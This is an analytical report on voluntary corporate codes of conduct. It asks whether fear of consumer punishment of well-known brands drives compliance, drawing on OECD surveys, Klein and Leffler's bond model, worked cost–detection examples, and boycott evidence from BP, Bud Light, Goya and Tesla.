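# Voluntary Codes of Conduct for Firms With and Without Consumer Brands

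## What voluntary codes are and why brands are thought to matter

A voluntary code of conduct is a published set of rules that a firm accepts without being legally required to. Clothing companies have promised in such codes to keep child labor out of their suppliers' factories, chemical makers to run safer plants, and AI companies to test their models before release. A common view is that firms keep these promises because consumers can punish a well-known brand that breaks them. On this view, a firm complies when breaking the code would cost it more in lost sales than complying would.

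The view that brands matter contains two claims. The first is that codes change behaviour mainly where firms fear consumers who care about brands. The second, inferred from the first, is that codes hardly reach unbranded producers, meaning firms whose names final buyers never see, such as a soy farm or a contract factory. The second claim may not follow, because an unbranded factory may sew for a company with a famous brand, and that company may insist on the code. Even if fear of consumers were the only motive, it could still affect unbranded producers through the companies they supply.

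Mayer and Gereffi (2010) made an academic version of the brand argument in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*. They expected private rules for business to flourish only where lead firms (the companies that design or sell the final product and set terms for suppliers) are powerful, brand identity is strong, activists can organise, and the rules suit the firm's commercial interests. They reasoned that a firm whose customers buy an image more than an observable quality is easier to single out and has more to lose from bad publicity. As contrasts, they cited ADM and Cargill, agricultural companies that have enormous leverage over their suppliers but are almost unknown to shoppers, and Flextronics, a large supplier to electronics companies. They used these examples to illustrate their hypothesis, which they did not test.

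The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had reached a similar position nine years earlier. Its *Private Initiatives for Corporate Responsibility* (2001) reported that campaigns in the clothing industry had largely ignored the unbranded part of the market, and that pressure could be weak on firms with low visibility, no brand to protect and few legal or regulatory pressures. That description does not cover unbranded firms that regulators watch closely.

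### Who writes codes and who checks them

Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, complains that people use the phrase "industry code of conduct" for almost anything, from an association's unenforced ethical aspirations to rules that a legislature has passed. This report excludes legislated rules because they are not voluntary. The remaining codes differ mostly in who wrote them and who checks compliance.

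Many firms write their own codes. Levi Strauss, the American jeans maker, did so in 1991 and cited its bans on forced and child labour as a reason not to buy from China. Industry associations write codes for their members, as the chemical industry did with its safety programme, Responsible Care. Sonderegger (2022), in *Governing spillovers of agricultural land use through voluntary sustainability standards*, gives Fairtrade as an example of a standard from a non-governmental organisation and China Green Food as one from a government. The company example is ADM's responsible-soybean standard, which is surprising because Mayer and Gereffi had used ADM to show how little a large firm without a consumer brand needs to worry. At least one such firm has therefore written a code, though this does not show that farming practices changed.

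Codes vary as much in how compliance is checked as in who writes them. *Cross-Sector Alliance Learning and Effectiveness of Voluntary Codes of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Arya and Salk, 2006) describes the United Nations Global Compact as simply a list of nine principles for firms to follow. Under the early clothing codes, including Nike's, each firm monitored and reported on itself, and outsiders gave the results little credit. Other companies pay an auditor, such as the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which inspected factories in Asia. Auditors' reports usually go in confidence to the company that commissioned them.

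The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, independently inspected Cambodia's clothing factories, though it had never monitored workplaces before. Vogel (2006), in *The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct*, ranks the result among the more effective cases of private regulation. But the main reward came from the United States government, which had agreed to raise Cambodia's textile quota if the factories substantially complied with labour law. The case is therefore weak evidence about consumers and brands.

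### What the early surveys found

The OECD's *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001) examined 246 codes. Companies issued 118, industry and trade associations 92, partnerships (mainly of campaign groups and unions) 32, and intergovernmental bodies 4. Labour standards appeared in 148 codes and the environment in 145. Much of the content was modest. About two-thirds of the codes on each subject included a promise to obey the law, and only 30 per cent of the labour codes included freedom of association, the right trade unions depend on.

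Enforcement clauses depended a good deal on the author. The percentages below come from the OECD's counts.

| Provision in the text | Company codes | Association codes | Partnership codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | 30% | 4% | 16% |
| Formal complaint body | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Penalties or other consequences for a breach | 42% | 40% | 78% |
| Performance reports to outsiders | 20% | 33% | 47% |

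Most of the inspection clauses in the inventory come from its 45 codes for contractors and other suppliers, 71 per cent of which provided for possible site visits. The high figure for inspection in company codes therefore mainly reflects promises to inspect other firms. These were often contract factories, so the codes of branded companies did extend, at least on paper, to unbranded producers.

Provisions for independent monitoring were rarer. Jenkins (2001), in *Codes of Conduct*, a study for the United Nations Research Institute for Social Development (UNRISD), used an earlier version of the OECD's figures and found them in just over a tenth of the codes, and in only four of more than a hundred company codes.

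Jenkins also observed that labour codes clustered in garments, footwear, sports goods, toys and retailing, where products usually carry well-known names and campaigners had been active. This pattern gives the brand argument much of its appeal. However, environmental codes clustered in chemicals, forestry, oil and mining, which, apart from oil, have few names that shoppers would recognise. The codes of mining, oil and gas companies were also not clearly weaker than those of clothing companies. Of the 23 mining, oil and gas codes in the OECD's inventory, 17 provided for internal reporting and performance audits, although only five had a monitoring system for their labour promises. Of the 37 clothing codes, 23 made no provision for monitoring.

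Some firms with famous brands had no code. A well-known brand seems to do little to make a firm adopt one until somebody attacks the brand. Jenkins noted that car makers were much less prominent in the debate than clothing companies. In mid-1999 OECD staff contacted nine French clothing firms with major brand names, and only one knew that codes of conduct existed. Japanese clothing companies reported no public pressure over labour standards.

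Firms say little about their motives for adopting codes. They cited protecting or improving reputation as an advantage in 51 of the 246 texts and customer loyalty in 21, but most texts gave no commercial reason. When the Conference Board, a business research group, asked 106 large companies about their motives in 1999, they rated common principles for global operations and limiting legal risk above reputation. This is weak evidence, because companies may not like to admit that they fear their customers, but it gives little support to the view that brand protection is the main motive.

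The inventory held only what respondents chose to send, and the OECD warned that the sample was neither random nor representative and that the texts could not show actual practice. The inventory is also old. By 2006 Vogel counted more than 250 codes for industries and products, most of them covering a small part of their sector. *Improving Environmental Outcomes Along Food Supply Chains* (Deconinck and Hobeika, 2022) describes further growth in corporate pledges that extend to suppliers.

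### Adoption, compliance and outcome

A count of codes measures adoption, which is how many firms have signed. Compliance is whether those firms do what the code requires, which takes training, record-keeping and internal controls. The OECD's *Making Codes of Corporate Conduct Work* treats the code itself as often just the first step. Outcome is the resulting change in the world.

Suppose a town has ten sewing factories that together employ 200 children. A clothing company buys from two of the factories, which employ 40 of the children, and signs a code against child labour, so adoption is complete. Both factories dismiss the children, and an honest inspector finds none there, so compliance is also complete. The 40 children then find work in the other eight factories, and the town still has 200 children sewing. If the two factories had instead hidden the children on inspection day, the company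 would still have adopted the code and the total would still be 200, but there would have been no compliance.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a paper on how organisations respond to outside pressure, makes a similar distinction between firms that do not practise their policies and firms that practise them faithfully but get no closer to the goal. The paper treats the second failing as more common and more consequential, and as the one that researchers overlook. The international standard ISO 14001 shows how it can arise. Auditors certify that a company has a system for managing its environmental effects, but a company with an excellent system can still pollute a river. *The hidden costs of global supply chain solutions* (2021) describes a related gap in supply chain research, much of which examines how private schemes operate and loses sight of whether they solve the problem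 that prompted them.

Signatories may have good outcomes even if the code has no effect, because of selection, the tendency of firms that would have behaved well anyway to be the ones that sign. Imagine five careful factories with two injuries a year per hundred workers and five careless ones with six. The careful factories sign a safety code because it requires no changes from them. A year later, signatories have a third of the injury rate of other factories, although the code has prevented no injuries. Selection can also bias the comparison the other way. Jenkins observed that companies often adopt a code after a public-relations disaster, as Shell did when it added human rights to its principles after criticism of its operations in Nigeria. If the worst offenders sign first, a code that works can appear ineffective. In a working paper on SA8000, a certified standard for working conditions,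 Hiscox therefore asks evaluators to follow performance over time, compare adopters with non-adopters and correct for selection.

Leakage is the shift of a harmful activity to producers or markets that the code does not cover. The children in the invented town are an example. The Accountability Framework's *Leakage* (2024) defines it as the displacement of harm from one area, supply chain or business to another, and considers commodity markets especially prone to it because control is tighter in some parts of the market than in others. Lima, Persson and Meyfroidt (2019), in *Leakage and boosting effects in environmental governance*, stress that the displacement is unintended. It can happen without anyone cheating. If a buyer turns away soy from newly cleared land and the farmer sells it to a less strict buyer, all three can truthfully report compliance with every rule that applies to them.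 The amount of leakage depends on how much of the market the code covers. This matters a great deal for the claim about unbranded producers, since the harm is most likely to shift to them.

### Kinds of firm, and what would count as evidence

Firms range from branded to unbranded. Branded marketers, at one end, own a brand but no factories. Nike, the standard example, spends heavily on its image and leaves manufacturing to contractors. A retailer with its own label is in a similar position, because shoppers who dislike how its beans were grown can blame the retailer.

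The contract factories that supply brands are unknown to the public and usually have several customers. Esbenshade (2012), in *Review of Private Regulation*, points out that one brand rarely takes most of a factory's output and that contracts are short, which limits what even a brand worried about its reputation can demand. A commodity producer, such as a farm, mine or mill, is even further from the consumer, since its output is mixed with that of other producers. A supplier to businesses, such as Flextronics or a maker of industrial chemicals, answers to its customers' purchasing departments. A publisher of free software or of AI model weights (a model's trained parameters) lets anyone download, run and alter its product. It may be famous among its users, but they pay nothing and so have no payment to withhold.

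The best evidence that brands matter would be a finding that, after bad publicity, branded firms comply more and achieve more than unbranded firms of similar size in the same industry and under the same law. The firms must be similar in size because small firms, as Jenkins notes, are less visible, have tighter margins and are less able to monitor suppliers. Otherwise, a difference between branded and unbranded firms may only reflect their size.

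Evidence against the claim that brands matter would include branded firms that break their codes without losing anything, and unbranded industries that comply just as well. CorpWatch's *Absolving Your Sins and CYA* describes a possible example of the first. In 2008 a BBC investigation found British American Tobacco breaking its own marketing standards in Malawi, Mauritius and Nigeria by advertising and selling single cigarettes and sponsoring branded concerts with no age limit. One company doesn't settle the question, and smokers are less able than most customers to stop buying.

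The claim about unbranded producers gains support if they stay out of codes, sign without changing their behavior, or take business that stricter rivals turn down. Measured improvement among them counts against it, but the source of the pressure to improve also matters. If a branded buyer applied the pressure, codes reach further than the claim allows, and consumers may still be the ultimate cause. If the pressure came from elsewhere and the supply chain included no consumer brand, the improvement counts against both claims.

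Shareholders could provide such a push, since they can press any listed company, whether or not it is a household name, as Jenkins pointed out. Community pressure and the threat of regulation could also do so. Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating without Mandates*, conclude that the most effective voluntary environmental programmes depend on both. They also report that where studies detect an effect, it is generally small. This makes the test harder to interpret, because if codes achieve little anywhere, a poor result among unbranded firms is not evidence that the lack of a brand was the cause.

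## How a brand makes a broken promise costly

A brand can serve as a deposit that a firm forfeits if it cheats its customers. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out how large that deposit must be to keep a firm honest. The paper covers product quality, not codes of conduct, but the brand argument for codes depends on the same reasoning.

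### The brand as a bond

Klein and Leffler imagined a market in which no court enforces contracts. Sellers promise high quality, and buyers discover only after paying whether they received it. Managers care about money and place no value on honesty. Buyers know which firm made what they bought. If a firm cheats one of them, all the others soon hear of it and never trust that firm again.

Even such well-informed buyers can't keep every seller honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. Suppose a good pair of shoes costs $30 to make, a bad pair costs $20, and good shoes sell for $30. An honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, while a firm that sells bad shoes as good ones makes $10 a pair until its customers leave. Buyers who understand this will pay no more than $20 for any shoes, so nobody will make good ones.

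A higher price gives the firm a reason to keep its promise. If good shoes sell for $35, a firm earns $5 a pair for as long as it stays honest, or $15 a pair once if it cheats. Klein and Leffler showed that honesty is more profitable when the firm's future income from honest sales, valued in today's money, exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. If customers buy shoes every year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a premium of just over 50 cents a pair above cost is enough. If they bought shoes only once in ten years, the premium would have to exceed $6, because the firm would wait much longer for repeat sales. Klein and Leffler called the premium "protection money" that consumers pay to make the firm keep its promise.

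The premium attracts new firms, but they cannot win customers by cutting the price, since buyers take a low price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. They compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. Klein and Leffler compared this spending to collateral. Even an advertisement with no information about the product shows buyers that the firm has spent money it can recover only by keeping them. Klein and Leffler noted that cheap generic products had 7 per cent of the market for ordinary aspirin but 1 per cent for children's aspirin, where buyers would be most afraid of a bad product. That fits the theory, though parents may simply prefer a familiar name.

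Assets other than a consumer brand can also serve as collateral. One example is a specialised machine that its owner could resell only at a heavy loss, because the owner needs customers to earn back its cost. A company can also create collateral for the firms it deals with. The brewer Coors seems to have given its wholesalers exclusive territories so that they had a profitable business to lose if they failed to keep its unpasteurised beer cold. A clothing company could likewise pay a contract factory more than the going rate. An unbranded firm can therefore have a lot to lose, but its business customers, not the public, can take it away.

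### Promises that buyers cannot check

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers discover that shoes are bad by wearing them. Labour and environmental codes mostly concern credence attributes, which buyers cannot check even after using the product. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). For example, a shoe glued by a twelve-year-old wears as well as one glued by an adult. If buyers never learn that a firm has broken its promise, they keep buying, and even a very large premium gives the firm no reason to keep it.

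The firm's own assurances are little help, since a dishonest firm would give the same ones. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes Cathy Wessells's observation that consumers generally trust an independent third party more than the producer. Someone other than the buyer and the seller, such as an auditor, a journalist or an activist, has to check whether the firm is keeping its promise.

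*Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) models an activist who may investigate one of two firms selling similar products and tell consumers whether its methods are clean or harmful. The prospect of an investigation can lead one or both firms to adopt cleaner, more expensive methods, even though consumers never observe the difference themselves. But *Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World* (van der Made, 2019) points out that this activist is unusually powerful, because investigating costs nothing and the message reaches every consumer.

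In van der Made's model, informing more consumers costs the activist more, and the firm can respond by cutting its price. The damage to the firm depends on what buyers believed beforehand. If nobody would pay more than $1 for the clean product, and buyers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the firm's methods are harmful, the firm charges 90 cents and sells to everyone. After a thorough exposure it does best to charge 50 cents and sell to half the buyers, so its profit falls from 90 cents per potential customer to 25. If buyers had put the chance at 40 per cent, the firm would have been charging only 60 cents, and its profit would fall from 60 cents to 25. Firms that buyers already distrust therefore lose less from exposure, and van der Made finds that they are more likely to refuse to change.

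Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, treat a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activist makes a demand, promises a reward *r* if the firm accepts and threatens harm *h* if it refuses. The firm gives in if

π(new practices) + *r* ≥ π(current practices) − *h*,

where π is its profit. In other words, the reward and the harm together must be worth at least as much as the change costs. Baron and Diermeier expect activists to rely mainly on harm. Praise is expensive to supply, since a seal of approval may need continual auditing, and shoppers may ignore it. They also expect harm to be cheap to inflict on a consumer brand and expensive to inflict on an industrial supplier, because the public can easily avoid one brand of petrol but has no part in the market for earth-moving equipment.

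An activist can attack a company that has never signed a code, but a published code makes the accusation simpler because the company has already said what it should be doing.

The threat of a boycott can influence firms even if no one carries it out. Sam and Innes (2004), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 319 manufacturers that the US Environmental Protection Agency had invited to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals voluntarily. None of the 319 faced a boycott of its own, but they still found that the risk of a boycott or of environmental lobbying made firms more likely to join the program and to reduce pollution. Their measure of boycott risk was rough: whether activists were boycotting some product of the firm's industry. If the finding is right, a count of actual boycotts understates their influence, because the firms most afraid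 of a boycott give in before one starts.

### When keeping a code pays

A simple inequality combines the bond with the problem of detection. Let *C* be what it costs a firm each year to do what its code requires. Let *p* be the chance that in a given year somebody finds a breach, publicises it and ties it to the firm. Let *L* be the profit that the firm then loses. A firm that cares only about profit keeps the code when

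*C* < *p* × *L*.

Klein and Leffler in effect set *p* at 100 per cent, because the buyers in their model always find out about a broken promise. For credence attributes, *p* may be close to zero.

An invented company with a famous name sells 10 million pairs of shoes a year and makes $40 on each. Its code costs $1 a pair, so *C* is $10 million. If exposure cuts its sales by 5 per cent for two years, it loses the margin on a million pairs, so *L* is $40 million. The company keeps the code only if *p* is above 25 per cent.

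An unbranded maker that produces just as many pairs, pays the same dollar a pair for the code and has a margin of $2 a pair would lose only $2 million from the same 5 per cent fall in sales, so it would not comply even if exposure were certain. But if one branded customer took 60 per cent of its output and would leave for two years after an exposure, the maker would lose the margin on 12 million pairs, or $24 million, in each of those years. It would then comply if *p* were above about 42 per cent.

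The 5 per cent is an assumption, but it has some support. Besley and Ghatak (2007), in *Retailing public goods*, cite British figures in which 83 per cent of consumers intended to act ethically regularly and around 5 per cent consistently shopped that way. If only the consistent shoppers stopped buying from the shoe company, and they were as common among its customers as in the population, it would lose about 5 per cent of its sales. The result is sensitive to this number. At a loss of 1 per cent, *L* is $8 million and even the famous company ignores its code.

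In Besley and Ghatak's model, some consumers care about a cause and others do not, and the two groups buy different brands. Competition lowers the price of the ethical brand until the premium that caring consumers pay exactly covers the cost of the good it does. This works if firms do what they announce. If they can cheat secretly, Klein and Leffler's objection applies. A firm whose premium only covers the cost of its promise has no profit to lose by breaking it, so the premium must exceed that cost to deter cheating.

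A famous name is therefore not enough where *p* is low, and *p* can easily be low, because somebody has to find the breach, a newspaper has to report it, and the story has to name the company. If each has an even chance once the one before it has happened, *p* is 12.5 per cent, half the level at which compliance would be worthwhile for the shoe company. This may partly explain why the OECD found so little awareness of codes among well-known French clothing brands.

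A company's incentive to comply depends on how much a breach raises the chance of a scandal, because a company that does its best can still be unlucky with a supplier or face a false accusation. If a compliant shoe company has a 10 per cent chance of a scandal each year, compliance pays only if a breach would raise that chance above 35 per cent.

### Reaching an unbranded firm through its buyer

The second shoemaker has no brand to protect, but it may still comply because its customer has one. Baron and Diermeier describe a real campaign of this kind. The Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests. Few members of the public could have boycotted Boise Cascade, so the group first targeted its customers, including the copy-shop chain Kinko's and the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's. Lowe's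 agreed before any of the advertisements against it had run. Without these buyers, Boise Cascade faced losing part of its market, and it agreed to stop. The order of events supports the theory, although Kinko's may have needed little persuading, since it had also concluded that the demand fit its existing environmental policy.

The customer must, however, buy enough to matter to the supplier. In the shoe example, a buyer that takes less than a quarter of the factory's output cannot make compliance profitable for the factory by threatening to leave for two years, even if it is certain to discover every breach. Esbenshade observes that one brand rarely takes most of a factory's output, so 60 per cent is a generous assumption. If the factory can apply the code only to the pairs it makes for that customer, the cost of compliance falls to $6 million and the detection threshold to 25 per cent.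 The factory can do this with a rule about which glue to use, but not with a rule about fire exits.

The buyer can also change *L* and *p* itself. If it pays the factory an extra dollar a pair, the factory's margin on those pairs rises to $3, *L* rises to $36 million and the threshold drops from 42 to about 28 per cent. If it sends inspectors, it raises *p*, since they can enter a factory that a journalist cannot. But it will spend this money only if it fears losing sales. A brand that expects no scandal even has some reason to avoid inspecting, because it would have to act on what it learned.

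A supplier may depend on other firms besides its customers, and campaigners who can pressure one of those firms may not have to involve consumers at all. In what Baron and Diermeier call an extreme example, animal-rights activists pressured the bank, insurance broker and auditor of Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, and even local taxi firms.

### Whether a good image protects a firm

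So far I have assumed that a more valuable brand means a larger loss. A rival prediction is that a strong image reduces the damage from a scandal, because people give a firm they admire the benefit of the doubt. If loyalty halved the shoe company's loss of sales to 2.5 per cent, *L* would be $20 million and *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent. The best-loved brands would then be among the least constrained by their codes. If customers instead felt betrayed and the loss of sales doubled to 10 per cent, the threshold for *p* would fall to 12.5 per cent.

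*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes how the brewer Anheuser-Busch's image gave it some protection. In 1982 the American civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the company with a boycott unless it gave Black-owned banks, wholesalers and suppliers 15 per cent of its business. The company publicised its record, which included a workforce that was 18 per cent minority and $10 million on deposit in minority-owned banks. The campaign stalled, and Jackson withdrew much of his criticism after meeting the chairman in 1983. But Anheuser-Busch had a fairly good record to point to, so the case does not show that a good image protects a company that has broken its word.

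BP's environmentally friendly image made one attack by activists less likely and another more effective. The oil company accepted early that climate change called for action, and Greenpeace praised it. When Greenpeace and other groups began a boycott of ExxonMobil in 2001, they contrasted ExxonMobil with oil companies that had accepted the problem. Yet a Greenpeace campaigner also said that BP's green brand had spurred activists to hold it to its implicit promises, and in 2002 BP left a group that was lobbying to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge. Only sales figures from actual scandals, such as BP's 2010 oil spill, can show whether such an image does more to protect a company or to expose it to attack.

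### Motives other than lost sales

Klein and Leffler assumed that managers were not honest, to see what the market could do on its own. Real managers may want to keep their promises. Baron's *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001) distinguishes altruism from profit-seeking and fear of activists as reasons for a firm to behave responsibly. If the shoe company's owners would willingly give up 30 cents a pair to keep their word, only $7 million of the cost has to be justified by fear, and the threshold falls from 25 to 17.5 per cent. Owners of an unbranded factory might also be willing to give up some profit to keep their word.

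Managers can also care less about the future than the inequality assumes. A manager who expects to leave the company next year, or whose company is about to fail, will not be there to bear most of *L*. Similarly, Klein and Leffler argue that if buyers know a firm will close on a certain date, no premium can keep it honest in its last round of sales.

Employees are another source of pressure. Besley and Ghatak mention research on firms that use social responsibility to attract motivated workers, who would be harder to recruit after a scandal. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes the early successes of AI workers' activism partly to their bargaining power, since employers were competing for scarce talent. A company with no consumer customers may still depend on such workers.

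Finally, a firm may join a code to influence how the government treats it. Sam and Innes found that companies joined the pollution programme partly because they expected fewer inspections, and that inspectors did go easier on them, although the agency had officially promised no such favour. The threat of new regulation can also motivate firms, as can the fear that one firm's scandal will damage the whole industry if outsiders cannot tell its members apart. These pressures give a firm more to lose by breaking a code, even if shoppers don't know its name.

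## What boycotts and bad publicity cost branded firms

The shoe example in the last section assumed that exposure would cost the company 5 per cent of its sales for two years. Researchers have measured losses from nothing to about 40 per cent of sales, but most were smaller than the example assumed or ended much sooner.

### What shoppers say and what they buy

Most people tell pollsters that they would pay more for clothes from factories with decent working conditions. *The Socially Conscious Consumer* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) cites a 1999 American survey in which 76 per cent of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. Yet in 2008 Americans spent less than $4 each on Fair Trade goods. Survey respondents don't have to spend the money, and it is awkward to tell an interviewer that you don't mind sweatshops. But shops stocked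 few Fair Trade goods, so low spending does not prove that the respondents were insincere.

Experiments in real shops avoid this problem. In one that Hainmueller and Hiscox describe, a Michigan department store displayed two groups of identical athletic socks and labelled one group as made under good working conditions. At equal prices, only 43 per cent of buyers took the labelled socks, fewer than if they had chosen at random. When the labelled socks cost more, about 25 per cent still bought them. Perhaps a quarter of these shoppers cared about working conditions, and many of the others did not notice the label or did not believe it.

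Hainmueller and Hiscox ran a larger experiment with the clothing company Gap in 111 of its Banana Republic outlet stores, over four weeks in 2010. They randomly assigned each store to display a sign about fair working conditions, a sign about fashion, or no sign. The sign about working conditions raised sales of a $130 women's linen suit by about 14 per cent compared with no sign, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 26 per cent. The fashion sign had no clear effect on sales of the suit, and neither sign had a detectable effect on sales of $18 yoga trousers or $12 T-shirts. Outlet shoppers are looking for bargains, and only the company vouched for the claim on the sign, so a certified label in an ordinary shop might raise sales more.

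These experiments measure the reward for making a promise but not *L*, the penalty for breaking one. Ravi and Teitelbaum (2025) measured both in *Fast fashion or clean clothes*. They surveyed 2,014 Americans in 2018 and repeatedly asked them to choose one of three garments, or none, while varying the price, brand, style and labels at random. They used the choices to calculate what each feature was worth to people in dollars.

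Before choosing jeans, most respondents read a news story about the clothing chain H&M. A story about it ignoring a supplier's violent suppression of a union reduced the amount people would pay for its jeans by about $3. A story about it breaking a promise to pay living wages, which is close to breaking a code, reduced that amount by a little over $2. Positive stories about agreements with unions added about $2 in one version and $1 in the other, though the $1 increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

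What a label promised mattered more than whether the news was good or bad. A label certifying that a sweater involved no child labour was worth almost $17, while labels about living wages, unions and the treatment of women were worth around $8 each. When Ravi and Teitelbaum simulated a $10 rise in the cost of the labelled sweater alone, the child-labour premium shrank by about 35 per cent and the premium for the women's label by about 45 per cent. A story about children working in its factories would probably harm a company more than one about a banned union.

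The survey respondents spent no money and had all read the story a few minutes earlier. A real shopper has to come across the news, remember it in the shop and care enough to act on it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money Where* (2023) summarises a study that found little sign of American consumers acting on their stated concerns. It notes that the media reveal thousands of corporate incidents a year, far more than anyone could keep track of while shopping. More publicity would narrow the gap between what shoppers say and what they buy if this is the main reason for it, but not if shoppers already know about the incidents and don't want to pay.

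### BP after the oil spill

BP's 2010 oil spill is a good test because shoppers could hardly have missed it. A blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and more than 200 million gallons of oil leaked into the sea. From 2000 to 2008 the company had advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum", and surveys had ranked it the greenest of the big oil companies.

*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) compared BP petrol stations with stations in postal districts that had no BP. In May 2010, the first full month of the spill, BP stations' margin over the wholesale price fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others. The average American station earned a margin of about 16 cents that year, so the fall was as much as 18 per cent. The fall did not last, and it averaged 1.1 cents over the whole period before BP sealed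 the well in September.

Sales volumes recovered more slowly. Barrage and colleagues had data only on drivers who paid with fleet cards, which businesses and local governments issue to their staff. These drivers bought 4.2 per cent less petrol from BP in May and 7.5 per cent less in June, and they were still buying 4.8 per cent less in December, when the data end. They may not be typical, because their employers paid for the petrol. If other customers reacted the same way, the average BP station earned about 11 per cent less from petrol during the five months of the spill.

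Some of this loss fell on independent dealers, who own or lease most American petrol stations and had no part in the drilling. Legal costs were a bigger threat to BP's finances than lost sales to drivers. The company later agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case alone.

After the spill, prices at BP stations fell less in areas where BP had advertised more. BP may have advertised more where people already liked it, so Barrage and colleagues used the timing of elections to isolate the effect of advertising. Political campaigns crowd out other advertisements, and election dates are unrelated to local opinion of BP. They estimated that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a local television market reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents a gallon, about as much as the spill lowered prices on average.

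BP's advertising protected it most in places with many hybrid cars and members of environmental groups, the opposite of what would be expected if customers punish a company harder for betraying its image. The advertising had no detectable effect on fleet-card volumes, but there are signs that it kept dealers loyal. BP's share of stations fell by about 6 per cent in areas with little advertising, with no detectable fall elsewhere.

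BP's advertising reduced *L* in the inequality. This fits poorly with the theory of the brand as a bond, in which money spent on a brand is money the firm stands to lose. The spending seems to have worked more like insurance, perhaps by persuading drivers that the spill was bad luck, though an official commission traced it to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors. This is one company and one disaster, but it suggests that advertising can sometimes protect a firm for less money than safer practices would.

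### Sweatshop campaigns and everyday scandals

The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child followed 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000, during the American campaigns against sweatshops. According to Bartley's account in Ohio State University's *Study finds why some firms are named and shamed by activists*, the campaigns reduced sales at specialised clothing and footwear brands and hurt share prices, at least for a while. Slides by the sociologist Sarah Soule (Soule (2021)) put the fall in sales at 4.7 per cent and share returns at 1.5 per cent below what investors would otherwise have expected.

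The 4.7 per cent is close to the 5 per cent in the shoe example, but a scandal would not necessarily cost every branded firm that much. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations* reports that the campaigns reduced sales only among certain types of firm. Activists also chose their targets carefully, so the companies they attacked were probably more vulnerable than most.

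The evidence on everyday scandals conflicts. Dube, Lee and Wang (2026), in *Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News*, tracked visits to the shops of more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020 after bad news about a firm's environmental, social or governance (ESG) record. On average, visits did not change, because they fell in the counties that care most about such issues and rose in those that care least. Visits did fall on average when national or global media covered the story. Even among the most concerned consumers, the drop disappeared within six weeks. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more* (2026) reports a difference in spending of only about 3 per cent between more and less socially conscious areas.

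Other researchers find larger and longer-lasting effects. *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026) uses barcode records from shops and finds that negative environmental and social news significantly reduces demand for a company's products. Chicago Booth describes research in which sales fell immediately after a scandal and were still declining six months later.

One possible explanation is that shoppers can switch shampoos more easily than supermarkets, so barcode data would show a reaction that data on shop visits miss. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because *Consumers Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance*, by Duan, Li and Michaely, also tracks visits to shops and finds a permanent fall. How long the effect lasts is therefore unresolved. Both sides agree that consumers react more strongly when a story gets more media attention, and that people in richer and more Democratic areas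 react most.

### Bud Light, Goya and Tesla

Three recent consumer boycotts in the United States had widely different results. In one, prominent conservatives called for a boycott of the beer brand Bud Light after it worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a social media promotion in April 2023. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) used the purchase records of a panel of 150,000 households and found that sales over the next three months were about 28 per cent lower than in the same months of earlier years. The decline lasted nearly eight months, and in the last quarter of 2023 sales were down by 32 per cent.

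Only about 15 per cent of Bud Light's previously loyal customers moved most of their beer spending to other brands in the first three months, mainly to Coors and Miller. But shops and bars responded to the lower sales by giving Bud Light less space, which reduced its sales further. This is probably why the sales decline in Democratic counties, at first much smaller than in Republican ones, grew over time. Some drinkers who had no objection to the promotion may have stopped seeing the beer.

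In July 2020 the chief executive of the food company Goya praised President Trump. Latino leaders called for a boycott of the brand, whose main customers are Latino, while Trump's supporters urged people to buy more. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent, and by 56 per cent in heavily Republican counties, but that the increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino customers did not significantly reduce their purchases.

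Buying in support of Goya was easier to organise than a boycott, because only about 7 per cent of American households regularly bought its products and could stop, while anyone could start. People seem less likely to shop in support of child labour. Still, Dube and colleagues found that visits rose after bad news in the least concerned counties, so gains among some customers may partly offset losses among others outside party politics too.

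Tesla may have suffered the largest loss of all. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties before and after October 2022, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter. It estimates that without his political activities, Tesla would have sold 1 to 1.26 million more cars in the United States between then and April 2025, an increase of 67 to 83 per cent. Most of the lost buyers chose other companies' electric and hybrid cars.

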